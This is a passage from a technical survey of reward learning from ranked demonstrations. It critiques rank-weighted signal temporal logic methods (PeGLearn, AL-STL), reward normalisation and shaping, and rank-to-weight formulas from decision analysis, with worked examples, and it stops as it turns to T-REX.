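Double counting also exaggerates near-ties. Two demonstrations with scores of 0.89 and 0.90 and ranks of 2 and 3 contribute 0.89 × 2 = 1.78 and 0.90 × 3 = 2.70, so a difference of about 1% in quality becomes a difference of 52% in contribution. Other weight formulas can reduce this effect.

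### Reversed penalties and long paths

Multiplying by rank has the opposite effect when scores are negative. If two bad demonstrations have scores of −3 and −2 and ranks of 1 and 2, their contributions are −3 and −4, so the milder violation receives the heavier penalty. A learner that can avoid only one of the two violations therefore gets a higher reward by committing the worse one. For demonstrations with ranks k and k + 1, the worse one receives at least as large a penalty only if its score is at least (k + 1)/k times the other in size. The worst demonstration must therefore be at least twice as bad as the second worst (own calculation).

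Bad demonstrations also have the lowest ranks, so what they show about danger has the least influence. Suppose one of ten demonstrations is bad, with a score of −1, and the best has a score of 1. Their ranks are 1 and 10, so the bad demonstration gives the obstacle a penalty of 1, while the best alone adds 10 to the goal's reward.

For good demonstrations, the difficulty is length. If a path visits no state twice, its undiscounted return under its own component reward is

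J(τⱼ | Rⱼ) = score(τⱼ) · (1 + 2 + … + L)/L = score(τⱼ) · (L + 1)/2.

The rank weight does not always make up for the advantage this gives to longer demonstrations. Suppose demonstration A has 9 states, a score of 1.0 and rank 2, and demonstration B has 29 states, a score of 0.8 and rank 1. They share only their start and goal. Under the aggregate reward, A's undiscounted return is 10.8 and B's is 14.2. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Puranic and colleagues used on their grids, the returns are 10.2 and 11.7, so the slower, lower-ranked path still has the higher return (own calculation).

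B's score is realistic under the grid weights. Speed has a weight of only 0.09, so a path with the worst possible value for speed and the best for everything else still scores 0.82.

Positive rewards along the path can also discourage the learner from finishing. On a nine-state path with a score of 1, moving back and forth between the seventh and eighth states earns about 0.83 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever gives a return of about 83, whereas entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode (own calculation). The reported policies did reach their goals, possibly because normalisation made the rewards negative, but the pseudocode gives no formula for normalisation.

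### Feedback during learning

Puranic and colleagues train the policy with a modified form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, the modified version evaluates the path so far against the hard requirements and adds the robustness values to the aggregate reward. It ends the episode when the agent reaches the goal or violates a hard requirement. Stopping at a violation partly makes up for how small the penalties from bad demonstrations are, since an agent that hits an obstacle can't go on to collect the reward at the goal.

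Puranic and colleagues also rely on this feedback to correct mis-ranking. They write that the algorithm compensates during this step if a nearly optimal demonstration ranks above a better one. Their argument is convincing when the two demonstrations differ in safety, but weaker when both are safe and one is merely slower or clumsier, because the feedback contains only the hard requirements. In the five crossings, if X and Y are equally far from any obstacle, both routes receive the same extra reward and the learner still goes through X. None of the reported experiments tests whether the policy recovers when two ranks are swapped.

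They also compare the feedback to potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof covers added rewards of the form γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), the discounted change in some function Ψ of the state. The pseudocode adds the robustness itself instead of its change, so the proof does not apply as it stands, and the feedback may change which policy is best. It must do so to correct a mis-ranking that had made the wrong policy optimal.

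When a task has several goals, the algorithm trains a path for each possible order of visiting them and keeps the path with the highest total robustness on the soft requirements. With k goals and no prescribed order, there are k! paths to compare, which is feasible for two or three goals but not for ten.

### Experiments on grids and Mountain Car

Puranic and colleagues tested the method on grids of 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells with randomly placed obstacles. A user drew the demonstrations by clicking on cells. One 5-by-5 experiment used one good and one bad demonstration, and the larger grids used two good, one bad and one incomplete. Training took between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes.

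They also used two standard test environments. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, and they divided its positions and speeds into a 50-by-50 grid. They compared their method with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE-IRL), which looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible about the demonstrator. The times are the average time taken to infer the reward.

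| Task | Demonstrations, MCE-IRL | Demonstrations, rank-weighted sum | Seconds, MCE-IRL | Seconds, rank-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 | 3.77 | 2.62 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 | 6.81 | 2.74 |
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 | 3.96 | 2.81 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 | 13.18 | 3.11 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 | more than 60 | 2.95 |

MCE-IRL used only optimal demonstrations, while the rank-weighted sum also used poor ones. On a grid with two goals to visit, MCE-IRL failed to learn a usable reward from 300 demonstrations, but the STL method found a safe path through both.

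The comparison is uneven because the STL method receives the specification as well as the demonstrations. The formulas specify where the obstacles and the goal are, and the speed requirement includes the length of the shortest path, which the experimenters computed by search. MCE-IRL has to infer this information from behaviour. The large differences in the table mostly measure how many demonstrations a specification can replace.

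Even with a specification, a method may need many demonstrations. Puranic and colleagues report in the 2023 paper that an earlier algorithm for safety-aware apprenticeship learning used similar temporal logic requirements and over 1,000 demonstrations on the 8-by-8 FrozenLake. The same paper lists lower minimums for MCE-IRL than the original paper did, with 50 demonstrations instead of 150 on the small FrozenLake grid and 300 instead of 800 on the large one. On the large grid, the advantage of using five demonstrations therefore falls from a factor of 160 to 60.

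Accuracy is harder to judge because Puranic and colleagues support their claim with colour maps beside the true reward rather than a measured error. They describe their reward for the 5-by-5 grid as more accurate than MCE-IRL's. The true reward is 2 at the goal, 1 on ordinary cells and 0 on two cells the agent should avoid. A reward that is zero on every cell outside the demonstrations cannot match that pattern closely, although it can still lead to a good policy.

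On FrozenLake, the experimenters also moved the holes after collecting the demonstrations. With five demonstrations from one 8-by-8 map, the agent learned to reach the goal on three other maps. The old aggregate reward contains no information about the new holes, so the agent must have learned about them from the feedback and its own exploration. On Mountain Car, the worst average number of exploration steps with the inferred reward was better than the best average with a hand-written reward.

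Reproducing these results requires correcting two of the printed formulas. The Mountain Car formula requires the distance to the flag to eventually be at most 0. Its robustness is 0 when the car succeeds, which would make every reward zero. The speed formula requires t to eventually be at most the target time, which every path satisfies at its start if t is the current time step. The experiments presumably used a shifted scale for the first and the arrival time for the second, as the 2023 paper does.

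The experiments provide little evidence about the rank weights. Puranic and colleagues did not run the method with equal weights, and when there is one good and one bad demonstration, the ranking only doubles the good one's influence. The results support the combination of the specification, the component rewards and the feedback.

### Random and continuous environments

The original method stores a reward for each state in a table. In a continuous environment, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the table would hold zero for nearly every state the learner visits. *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, by Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis later in 2021, extended the method to continuous states and to environments with random transitions. In their subsequent robot experiments, they assigned rewards to the states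 in the demonstrations as before, then fit a neural network or another regression model to those rewards. The model supplies rewards for the states in between.

The tabular and continuous versions can give different results for the same ranked demonstrations. Where demonstrations share a state, the table adds their contributions, while the continuous version's regression model, fitted by least squares to the separate contributions, predicts their average. Averaging removes the advantage a state gets from appearing in more demonstrations. In the five crossings, the average is (4 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2.67 for X and (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 for Y, so the learner would go through Y (own calculation).

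### PeGLearn: learning the requirement graph

Both versions still need the user to arrange the requirements in a graph, which becomes difficult when there are many. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, infer the graph from the demonstrations. Their algorithm, PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning), has three steps:

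1. For each demonstration, draw an arrow from every requirement to every other that it satisfies less well, provided the difference exceeds a small threshold. The difference is the weight of the arrow.
2. Average the arrows over all demonstrations.
3. Where two requirements have arrows in both directions, subtract the smaller from the larger and keep the remainder if it exceeds the threshold.

Suppose one demonstration has robustness values of 0.9 and 0.4 on two requirements, and another has 0.5 and 0.7. The first produces an arrow with weight 0.5 from requirement 1 to requirement 2, and the second produces an arrow with weight 0.2 in the other direction. Averaged over both demonstrations, the weights are 0.25 and 0.10, and subtracting them leaves an arrow with weight 0.15 from 1 to 2. This weight equals the difference between the requirements' average robustness values, 0.70 and 0.55. Apart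 from the thresholds, PeGLearn therefore orders the requirements by how well the demonstrations satisfy them on average (own calculation).

The ancestor formula then gives the most weight to the requirements that the demonstrators met best. That is reasonable if people do best at what they care about most, and Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrations reflect the demonstrators' intentions. But if all the demonstrators drive fast and too close to obstacles, speed will outweigh safety, and the ranking will favour the fastest drivers. This brings back some of the circularity, because the demonstrations help to set the standard by which they are ranked.

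Puranic and colleagues prove that if one demonstration is at least as good as another on every requirement, PeGLearn never gives it a lower score. Any set of non-negative weights has this property, so the theorem doesn't show that the learned weights are right. It also doesn't cover pairs in which each demonstration is better on a different requirement, where the weights decide the order.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated MiR100, a wheeled industrial robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding three randomly placed obstacles. Of the 30 demonstrations, 15 ended in a collision or ran out of time. Training on the learned reward led to success in 79% of 100 trials with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 90% with another, compared with 81% and 93% for an expert's hand-written reward. With 100 trials, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The demonstrations came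 from an agent trained on an expert reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when humans make mistakes.

In a user study, 146 people watched recordings of simulated driving and judged how well the driver kept to the lane, the speed limit and a safe distance. Puranic and colleagues compared the resulting orders of the three requirements with PeGLearn's by measuring the share of positions that differed. This share averaged 0.475 for PeGLearn, 0.660 for random orders and 0.724 for a clustering-based method. PeGLearn did clearly better than chance, but its orders still differed from the participants' at almost half the positions, so the paper's abstract overstates the result by describing the orders as matching.

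### AL-STL: ranking again after exploration

In all these versions, the reward stays fixed once the algorithm has inferred it from the demonstrations. If every demonstration takes a poor route, the aggregate reward contains nothing to attract the learner to a better one. AL-STL, the system in the 2023 paper by Puranic and colleagues, updates the reward as the learner explores:

1. Put the demonstrations in a store called the frontier.
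2. Infer the requirement graph, the scores, the ranks and the reward from the trajectories in the frontier.
3. Train a policy on this reward and record several new trajectories.
4. If the new trajectories are better on average than those in the frontier, use them to update the frontier, and return to step 2.

To compare trajectories, the algorithm uses a measure called the performance-graph advantage:

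PGA(τ) = (sum of robustness values) − λ · (sum of differences between all pairs of values).

The second term favours trajectories with balanced robustness values. For example, the values (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both sum to 4, but their pairwise differences add up to 6 and 2, respectively. With λ = 0.9, the trajectories' advantages are −1.4 and 2.2.

With three or more requirements, the penalty can become too strong. A trajectory with values of (1, 1, 1) has an advantage of 3 and beats (2, 1, 1), even though it is worse on one requirement and equal on the others. With n requirements, raising the highest value lowers the advantage whenever λ exceeds 1/(n − 1) (own calculation). The robot tasks in the paper had only two requirements each, so this could not happen there.

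Puranic and colleagues prove that the average advantage in the frontier rises whenever the algorithm updates it, because the algorithm accepts only better batches of trajectories. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce a better batch, and they rely on continued exploration to produce one.

They tested AL-STL on four simulated robot tasks with five demonstrations each. The demonstrations came from agents trained on an expert reward, but only four of the five succeeded at placing a cube and only three at opening a door. The last column gives the number of demonstrations the paper lists for successful inverse reinforcement learning and imitation methods.

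| Task | Training steps | Success in tests | Demonstrations in other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 200,000 | over 99% | 50 and 50 |
| Move to a surgical needle | 250,000 | over 99% | 100 and 100 |
| Place a cube | 10 million | 96% | 16 and 20 |
| Open a door | 5 million | 100% | 16 and 100 |

When the cube's target was on the table, the robot learned to push the cube there instead of lifting it. Puranic and colleagues think the demonstrations may not have included this behaviour.

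The original ranking has limited influence on these results. In every task except opening the door, new trajectories replaced the whole frontier at each update, so the demonstrations no longer directly affected the reward after the first update. Mis-ranking them could still distort the first round of training, but later rounds rank the robot's own attempts against the specification. This corrects mis-ranking more directly than the feedback in the original method, because each new ranking also counts soft requirements such as speed.

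The table does not show how much the five demonstrations contributed. The paper reports no run that used the specification and exploration without demonstrations, and several million training steps give the agent many chances to discover successful behavior by exploring. The advantage over other methods is also less certain than the last column suggests, because one of them, OPIRL, learned to open the door with 4 to 16 demonstrations, although its training was much less stable with 4.

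## Choosing the weights and a common scale

With weights equal to rank, the learner in the five crossings goes through X by 8 to 7. This narrow result depends on the formula that turns ranks into weights and on a reward of 1 meaning the same thing in all five component rewards.

### Weight times scale

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified positive scaling and potential-based shaping as changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore leaves the scale cⱼ of each component reward Rⱼ open. This already made the row sums of the return matrix unreliable, and it affects the aggregate reward in the same way:

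R(s) = w₁c₁R₁(s) + … + wₘcₘRₘ(s).

The influence of demonstration j depends on the product of its rank weight wⱼ and its scale cⱼ. If an algorithm returned R₅ at 1.2 times its present size, Y would reach 8 and tie with X. At 1.3 times, the learner would switch to Y (own calculation). Decision analysts face the same problem when weighting criteria such as cost and safety. A criterion's weight should grow with the range of its scale, but in practice people adjust the weight too little.

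### What the data leave open

Demonstrations leave more than the reward's scale undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward would remain undetectable even with unlimited data. One such change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward. The potential function Ψ must be zero wherever the task ends.

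The table gives their main results. It leaves out rewards for impossible moves. Where a reward may depend on the next state, it also leaves out changes that keep the reward's average the same.

| Data | Undetectable changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| A policy with random errors and a known error parameter | Shaping |
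| The exact return of every trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start |
| The exact order of all trajectories | At least positive scaling, and shaping with equal potential at all start states |
| Preferences between gambles over trajectories | Positive scaling, and shaping with equal potential at all start states |

Classic inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to the first row, which constrains the reward least. In the five crossings, the best demonstration is optimal under a reward of 1 on Y and 0 on X, but also under a reward of 1 on Y and 0.9 on X. With the second version as R₅, X would gain 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and lead by 12.5 to 7. Normalising would not remove this difference, because it sets only the range of a component reward and not the relative values within that range. Both versions are 0 on all other cells, so they already run from 0 to 1 (own calculation).

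The policy in the second row follows a Boltzmann model. The demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is zero for the best action and more negative the more return an action loses. The parameter β measures skill. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at high values they are almost always the best ones. If β is known, this behaviour reveals the scale of the reward, because mistakes that lose more return are rarer than smaller ones by a predictable amount. The scale cannot be determined when β is unknown, because doubling the reward and halving β leads to identical behaviour.

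Even a complete ranking of trajectories omits the distances between their returns, which matter when outcomes are random. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 10, 9 and 0. A policy that always produces the middle one is better than a policy that produces the best or the worst with equal probability, which averages 5. If the returns are 10, 1 and 0, the order is the same but the second policy is better. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues conclude that the exact order of trajectories is not enough to find the best policy in a random environment.

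With enough repeated comparisons, a judge's error rates can show how far apart two returns are, which a ranking alone does not show. In a common model of noisy comparisons with β = 1, a judge picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3 (own calculation). Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons leave less ambiguity than perfect ones. The result depends on this exact noise model and on many answers for each pair, and one person's single ranking of five demonstrations provides neither.

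Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each contains information the other lacks. Most sources from a single environment have similar gaps, so the researchers expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity more.

### Four ways to normalise

Before adding component rewards, a method must put them on a common scale. It can divide each reward by its range, standard deviation, maximum return or total.

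Dividing by the range (the largest reward minus the smallest) assumes that the extremes of all component rewards are equally important. One unusually good or bad state also shrinks the reward in every other state. Puranic and colleagues similarly scale robustness values before scoring, and in AL-STL they assume that the bounds of each requirement are known in advance.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives all the rewards the same spread across states. In T-REX, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs from one ranking, divided each network's output by its standard deviation and averaged the results. All five networks estimated the same reward, so there was no reason for one to vary more than another. But component rewards come from different demonstrations, and one may be concentrated on a few states for good reason. The standard deviation also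 depends on which states are used to calculate it.

The maximum return is the highest return that any policy can achieve under Rⱼ. Dividing Rⱼ by this maximum gives the best policy for that reward a return of 1. If all component rewards are non-negative, a policy's aggregate return is then a weighted sum of the fractions of the maximum return it achieves on each one, which makes the rank weights easy to interpret. Finding the maximum requires solving an extra reinforcement learning problem for every demonstration.

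Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, fix the total reward by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They do this so that statements about how far a demonstrator falls short of the optimum have a fixed meaning, not so that component rewards can be added. If component rewards were scaled this way before being added, every demonstration would have the same total reward, so one whose reward covers many states would have little for each.

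These choices can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a grid has 100 states, no path visits a state twice, and returns are undiscounted. Component reward A is 1 at a single state, and component reward B is 1 at ten states, but a path can visit at most five of those ten. The table shows the best possible return under each reward after normalisation (own calculation).

| Divide by | Best return under A | Best return under B | B relative to A |
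|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation over all states | 10.1 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| Maximum return | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the weights are equal and no path can collect both rewards, the learner follows B after the first two normalisations and A after the last. B's relative influence varies by a factor of ten across the normalisations, while linear rank weights for five demonstrations differ by at most a factor of five, so the normalisation can matter more than the ranking.

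Normalising can also remove information that the scale carries by design. In Puranic and colleagues' original method, the score sets the size of a good demonstration's component reward. Dividing each component by its largest reward removes the score and leaves only the rank weights. In the five crossings with evenly spaced scores from 0.2 to 1.0, normalising switches the choice from Y back to X.

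### Adding a constant

Normalising by range often includes subtracting the smallest reward so that all values lie between 0 and 1. When episodes differ in length, this subtraction can change both the best policy and the order of demonstrations.

Suppose a component reward is −10 at an obstacle, −1 on ordinary cells and 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. The best policy takes the shortest safe path. Rescaling the rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 makes them 0 at the obstacle, 0.9 on ordinary cells and 1 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering over ordinary cells forever then has a return of 90, compared with 8.7 for reaching the goal after nine ordinary cells. Dividing the original rewards by 10 without subtracting anything gives −1, −0.1 and 0, which leaves the best policy unchanged (own calculation).

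Puranic and colleagues prove in the AL-STL paper that multiplying the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the best policy. Their proof for added constants assumes a task that never ends, where adding c to every reward raises the value of every action by c/(1 − γ). In an episode that ends after N steps, the constant adds only c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which depends on N.

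Potential-based shaping explains the difference. In an endless task, adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential Ψ = −c/(1 − γ). If the task ends, the potential must be zero at the end, so the final move receives c/(1 − γ) instead of c. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10. With this larger final reward, every episode gains the same amount whatever its length, and the added constant is harmless again (own calculation).

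The AL-STL result also concerns the aggregate reward. Multiplying that reward by a constant scales all its components equally. The result doesn't imply that an algorithm can rescale each component separately before adding them, because that changes their proportions in the sum.

Even the finished reward can be rescaled safely only if the learner maximises nothing else. AL-STL also optimises the performance-graph advantage, sometimes as a bonus added to the return, so scaling the reward alone would change the balance between the two. For the cube task, Puranic and colleagues preserved the balance by scaling both the rewards and the robustness values by three. T-REX's robot experiments similarly include a fixed penalty for using too much force, and the scale of the learned reward determines the penalty's relative weight.

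### Shaping before normalisation

Shaping terms in the component rewards do not change the best policy for their weighted sum. If each component reward Rⱼ contains a shaping term with potential Ψⱼ, the sum contains a single shaping term with potential w₁Ψ₁ + … + wₘΨₘ. All the shaping terms must use the discount factor that the learner uses later, or they do not cancel.

This no longer holds if a method normalises after shaping. Suppose a component reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Shaping with a potential of 10 at one state halfway along the path adds 9.9 for entering that state and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The best policy does not change, but the range of the reward grows from 1 to 19.9. Dividing by the range reduces the goal's reward to 0.05, and the demonstration loses 95% of its influence on the aggregate (own calculation). Shaping changes a standard deviation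 or a total in the same way.

Returns are more reliable for this purpose, because shaping terms cancel along a path. Shaping changes the discounted return of every complete trajectory from a given start state by the same amount, −Ψ(s₀), so it does not change the difference between two policies' returns. Each component reward can then be divided by the difference between its best policy's return and that of a fixed reference policy, such as random behaviour. Shaping does not affect this divisor (own calculation), and neither do added constants when episodes have equal length. The reference policy still has to be chosen. If it is random behaviour, a component reward that random behaviour already satisfies well will have a small divisor and a large influence.

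### From ranks to weights

Once the component rewards share a scale, the next step is to choose a formula for their weights. Most candidate formulas come from decision analysis, where people rank criteria by importance because exact weights are hard to state. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, traces the linear and reciprocal formulas to a 1981 comparison of weighting methods.

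In the table, k is the rank and p = m − k + 1 is the position counted from the top. The last two columns show each formula applied to the five crossings, with unnormalised weights (own calculation).

| Formula | Weight | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Linear | k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Power, exponent 2 | k² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
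| Reciprocal | 1/p | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Sum-reciprocal | 1/p + k/m | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Rank-order centroid | (1/p + … + 1/m)/m | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.157 | 0.257 | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.547 |
| Fixed ratio 0.716 | 0.716ᵖ⁻¹ | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Exponential, base 2 | 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Top three | 1 if p ≤ 3, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
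| Centred linear | k − (m + 1)/2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

X wins under four formulas and Y under six, although all ten use the same ranking. Except with the centred weights, the result depends on the best demonstration's share of the total weight. X wins when that share is 33%, under linear weights, or 35%, under the fixed ratio. Y wins by less than 1% when it is 38%, under the sum-reciprocal formula. Y also wins at 46%, under centroid weights, and at 52%, under exponential weights.

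These shares change at different rates as the number of demonstrations grows. With a hundred demonstrations, the best one has 1% of the total under equal weights, 2% under linear, 5% under centroid, 19% under reciprocal and 50% under exponential weights (own calculation). An exponential formula with base 2 gives the best demonstration as much weight as the other 99 combined. If it ranks first by luck or by a judge's error, the other 99 cannot outweigh it.

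Danielson describes reciprocal weights as gentle in one passage and as extreme in another. Both descriptions can be right, because the comparison with centroid weights depends on the number of items. The centroid formula gives the first item a larger share than the reciprocal formula does when there are up to six items, and a smaller share when there are seven or more (own calculation).

The centroid has the clearest justification of these formulas. It averages the extreme cases among all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1 and never give a worse demonstration more weight than a better one. These cases put all the weight on the best demonstration, split it equally between the best two, among the best three, and so on. With five demonstrations, the second best receives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 in the five cases, so its centroid weight is 0.257. The centroid is a neutral choice only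 if all sets of weights that follow the ranking are equally plausible.

Power weights include equal and linear weights as special cases, with exponents of 0 and 1. In the five crossings, the choice switches to Y at an exponent of about 1.55. Top-n weights also have a parameter, the cut-off n. With only the best demonstration, the learner goes through Y. The best two produce a tie, the best three favour X, and the best four produce another tie. Each increase in n adds one complete vote, so a small change in the cut-off can reverse the result.

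### Negative weights

Centred weights are negative for the worse half of the demonstrations, which makes them examples to avoid. If each component reward is 1 on the visited cell and 0 elsewhere, a cell's total equals its number of visitors times the difference between their average rank and the overall average. The three visitors to X have an average rank of 2.67, and the overall average is 3, so X receives 3 × (2.67 − 3) = −1. The two visitors to Y have an average rank of 3.5, so Y receives 1. The number of visitors affects the size of a cell's total but can't make a negative total positive. Under linear weights, a cell with enough mediocre visitors can receive a higher total than a cell with a few excellent ones.

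The same calculation gives zero reward to a state that all demonstrations visit. If all five crossings end at the goal and reward it equally, the aggregate contains no reward for reaching it. A state that nobody visited also receives zero, which is more than X receives, so the learner may prefer unvisited states to a route that mediocre demonstrators used safely.

Centred weights are dangerous when the component rewards already contain penalties, as Puranic and colleagues' rewards for bad demonstrations do. For example, a weight of −2 would turn a penalty of −1 for hitting an obstacle into a reward of 2. Negative weights are suitable only when each component reward is positive in the states its demonstration visited.

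### Evidence from decision analysis

The similarity to decision analysis is exact in one respect. An analyst scores each alternative on several criteria and adds the scores with weights. Similarly, a policy's return under the aggregate reward is the weighted sum of its returns under the component rewards:

J(π | R) = w₁J(π | R₁) + … + wₘJ(π | Rₘ).

The policies correspond to the alternatives and the component rewards to the criteria, so studies of rank-based weights for criteria are relevant even though they don't involve demonstrations.

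A typical simulation draws a set of true weights, keeps only their order, and uses each formula to turn that order back into weights. The hit ratio is how often a formula's weights lead to the same best alternative as the true weights. Other measures record how much value the wrong choices lose.

*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) found that all the rank-based formulas it tested were surprisingly good at identifying the best alternative, and that centroid weights were the most accurate. According to Danielson, centroid weights beat equal, linear and reciprocal weights across many random problems. He adds that many analysts had previously considered equal weights good enough and didn't think it necessary to look for better ones.

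The way a simulation draws its true weights can favour one formula. If all weights that respect the order are equally likely, the average true weights are the centroid weights. The expected value of an alternative is then its value under the centroid weights, so choosing alternatives with any other formula cannot give a higher average value (own calculation). Good results for the centroid in such a simulation are therefore partly due to how the weights were drawn.

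A better test is to compare the formulas with real weights. Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, did this for eight formulas, using a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from people. The sum-reciprocal formula was closest on average by all four of their distance measures. Weights that fall by a fixed ratio of 0.716 from each position to the next also did well. In the five crossings, the sum-reciprocal formula favors Y and the fixed ratio favors X, so even two formulas with good empirical support can give different results in a close case.

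Danielson, who helped develop the sum-reciprocal formula, reports that it also outperforms linear, reciprocal and centroid weights in simulations. For power weights, he puts the best exponent at around 1.5 to 1.6 for most decision models. The switch from X to Y in the five crossings falls within that range. Chergui and Jiménez-Martín (2024) reviewed the comparisons, mostly simulations, in *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses*. According to Danielson, they found several outstanding formulas for pure rankings but no clear winner.

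Knowing how much the criteria differ in importance helps more reliably. When a person can say how much more important one criterion is than the next, for example "slightly" or "much", Danielson and the 2024 review both favour a version of the sum-reciprocal formula that includes these answers. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, simulated judgements with random errors and found that weights from ratio judgements, such as "twice as important", led to better decisions than rank-based weights at some of the error levels they tested. For ranked demonstrations, this suggests asking the judge for the size of the gaps as well as the order, or using the scores directly when a method has them.

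The evidence is weaker for demonstrations than for criteria. A person who ranks safety above cost has true weights in mind, at least roughly, so a formula can be judged by how close it comes to them, but a demonstration has no such true weight. The true reward may not even be a weighted sum of the component rewards, in which case no choice of weights can recover it. An analyst also compares only a few fixed alternatives, on criteria that share a scale, while a learner searches a vast number of policies for the one with the highest return and is therefore much more likely to find one that exploits an error in the sum.

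### Weights learned from data

An algorithm can also estimate from the data how much to trust each demonstrator. Kim and colleagues describe two lines of work that extend maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate either the demonstrators' expertise or a separate noise parameter for each of them. All the demonstrations then share a single reward, and a demonstrator's parameter determines how strongly their choices affect it.

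The Boltzmann model makes the connection to rank weights precise. Suppose that in the five crossings the person with rank k goes through X with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βₖd)), where d = R(X) − R(Y).

If the βₖ are fixed in advance, the most likely value of d is positive when β₁ + β₃ + β₄ is larger than β₂ + β₅ and negative when it is smaller. This is the same comparison as in the weighted sum, with βₖ as the weight (own calculation). Setting βₖ = k leads to X, and βₖ = 2ᵏ⁻¹ leads to Y, so a noise model with parameters based on the ranking still needs a formula that converts ranks to numbers.

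If the algorithm also estimates the parameters, the ranking is no longer necessary, but the result then favours the majority's choice. Suppose the βₖ can be any non-negative numbers. One possible explanation of the data is that X is better, its three visitors are experts and the other two people chose at random. The observed choices then have a probability of 1 × 1 × 1 × ½ × ½ = ¼, compared with ⅛ under the opposite explanation, in which Y is better. The most likely explanation therefore treats the best demonstrator as choosing at random (own calculation). Kim and colleagues object more generally that maximum-likelihood estimation tends to give high rewards to frequent behaviour even when it is not optimal.

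Having only one choice per person is an extreme case, and records of other choices can help. Suppose the five people, from worst to best, were right in 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% of many other decisions with known answers. If their errors are independent and X and Y are equally likely to be right beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a person with accuracy q a weight of log(q/(1 − q)). The weights are 0, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.94, so the total is 3.35 for Y and 2.23 for X (own calculation).

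This formula gives a negative weight only to someone who is wrong more than half the time. Using centred linear weights therefore assumes that demonstrators below the median choose worse than chance, which is plausible for sabotage or a consistent misunderstanding but rarely for ordinary clumsiness. The formula's weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. If several people learned the same bad habit from one instructor, an algorithm that estimates accuracy from agreement will rate them as highly accurate.

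Confidence-aware imitation learning adjusts the weights during training. It gives the recorded actions confidence values, trains a policy on the data weighted by these values, and uses a second loss to evaluate the policy and correct the confidences. The second loss needs information about quality that the demonstrations alone do not contain, such as a ranking of some of them. Otherwise, the method would protect against a mistaken majority no better than maximum likelihood does. Given this information, the weights do not have to follow a fixed formula and can vary within a demonstration, which is useful when a person performs the first half of a task well and the second half badly.

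Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on noise models that give each demonstrator a separate parameter, set from that demonstrator's known shortfall from the optimum. They construct datasets from which their own method, which uses these shortfalls as constraints, recovers a nearly correct reward. On the same datasets, every reward that the noise model selects rates the truly best policy below another policy by at least a fixed amount. The proof shows that such datasets exist but doesn't establish that they are common. It also assumes that both methods have accurate information about each demonstrator's shortfall, which is much more than a ranking provides.

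## Fitting a single reward to the ranking: T-REX and later methods

T-REX fits one reward function to the whole ranking, so it has no component rewards to put on a common scale and needs no formula for rank weights. Training still gives each demonstration a weight that depends on its rank, but these weights come from the loss function and change as the learned reward improves.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise ranking loss

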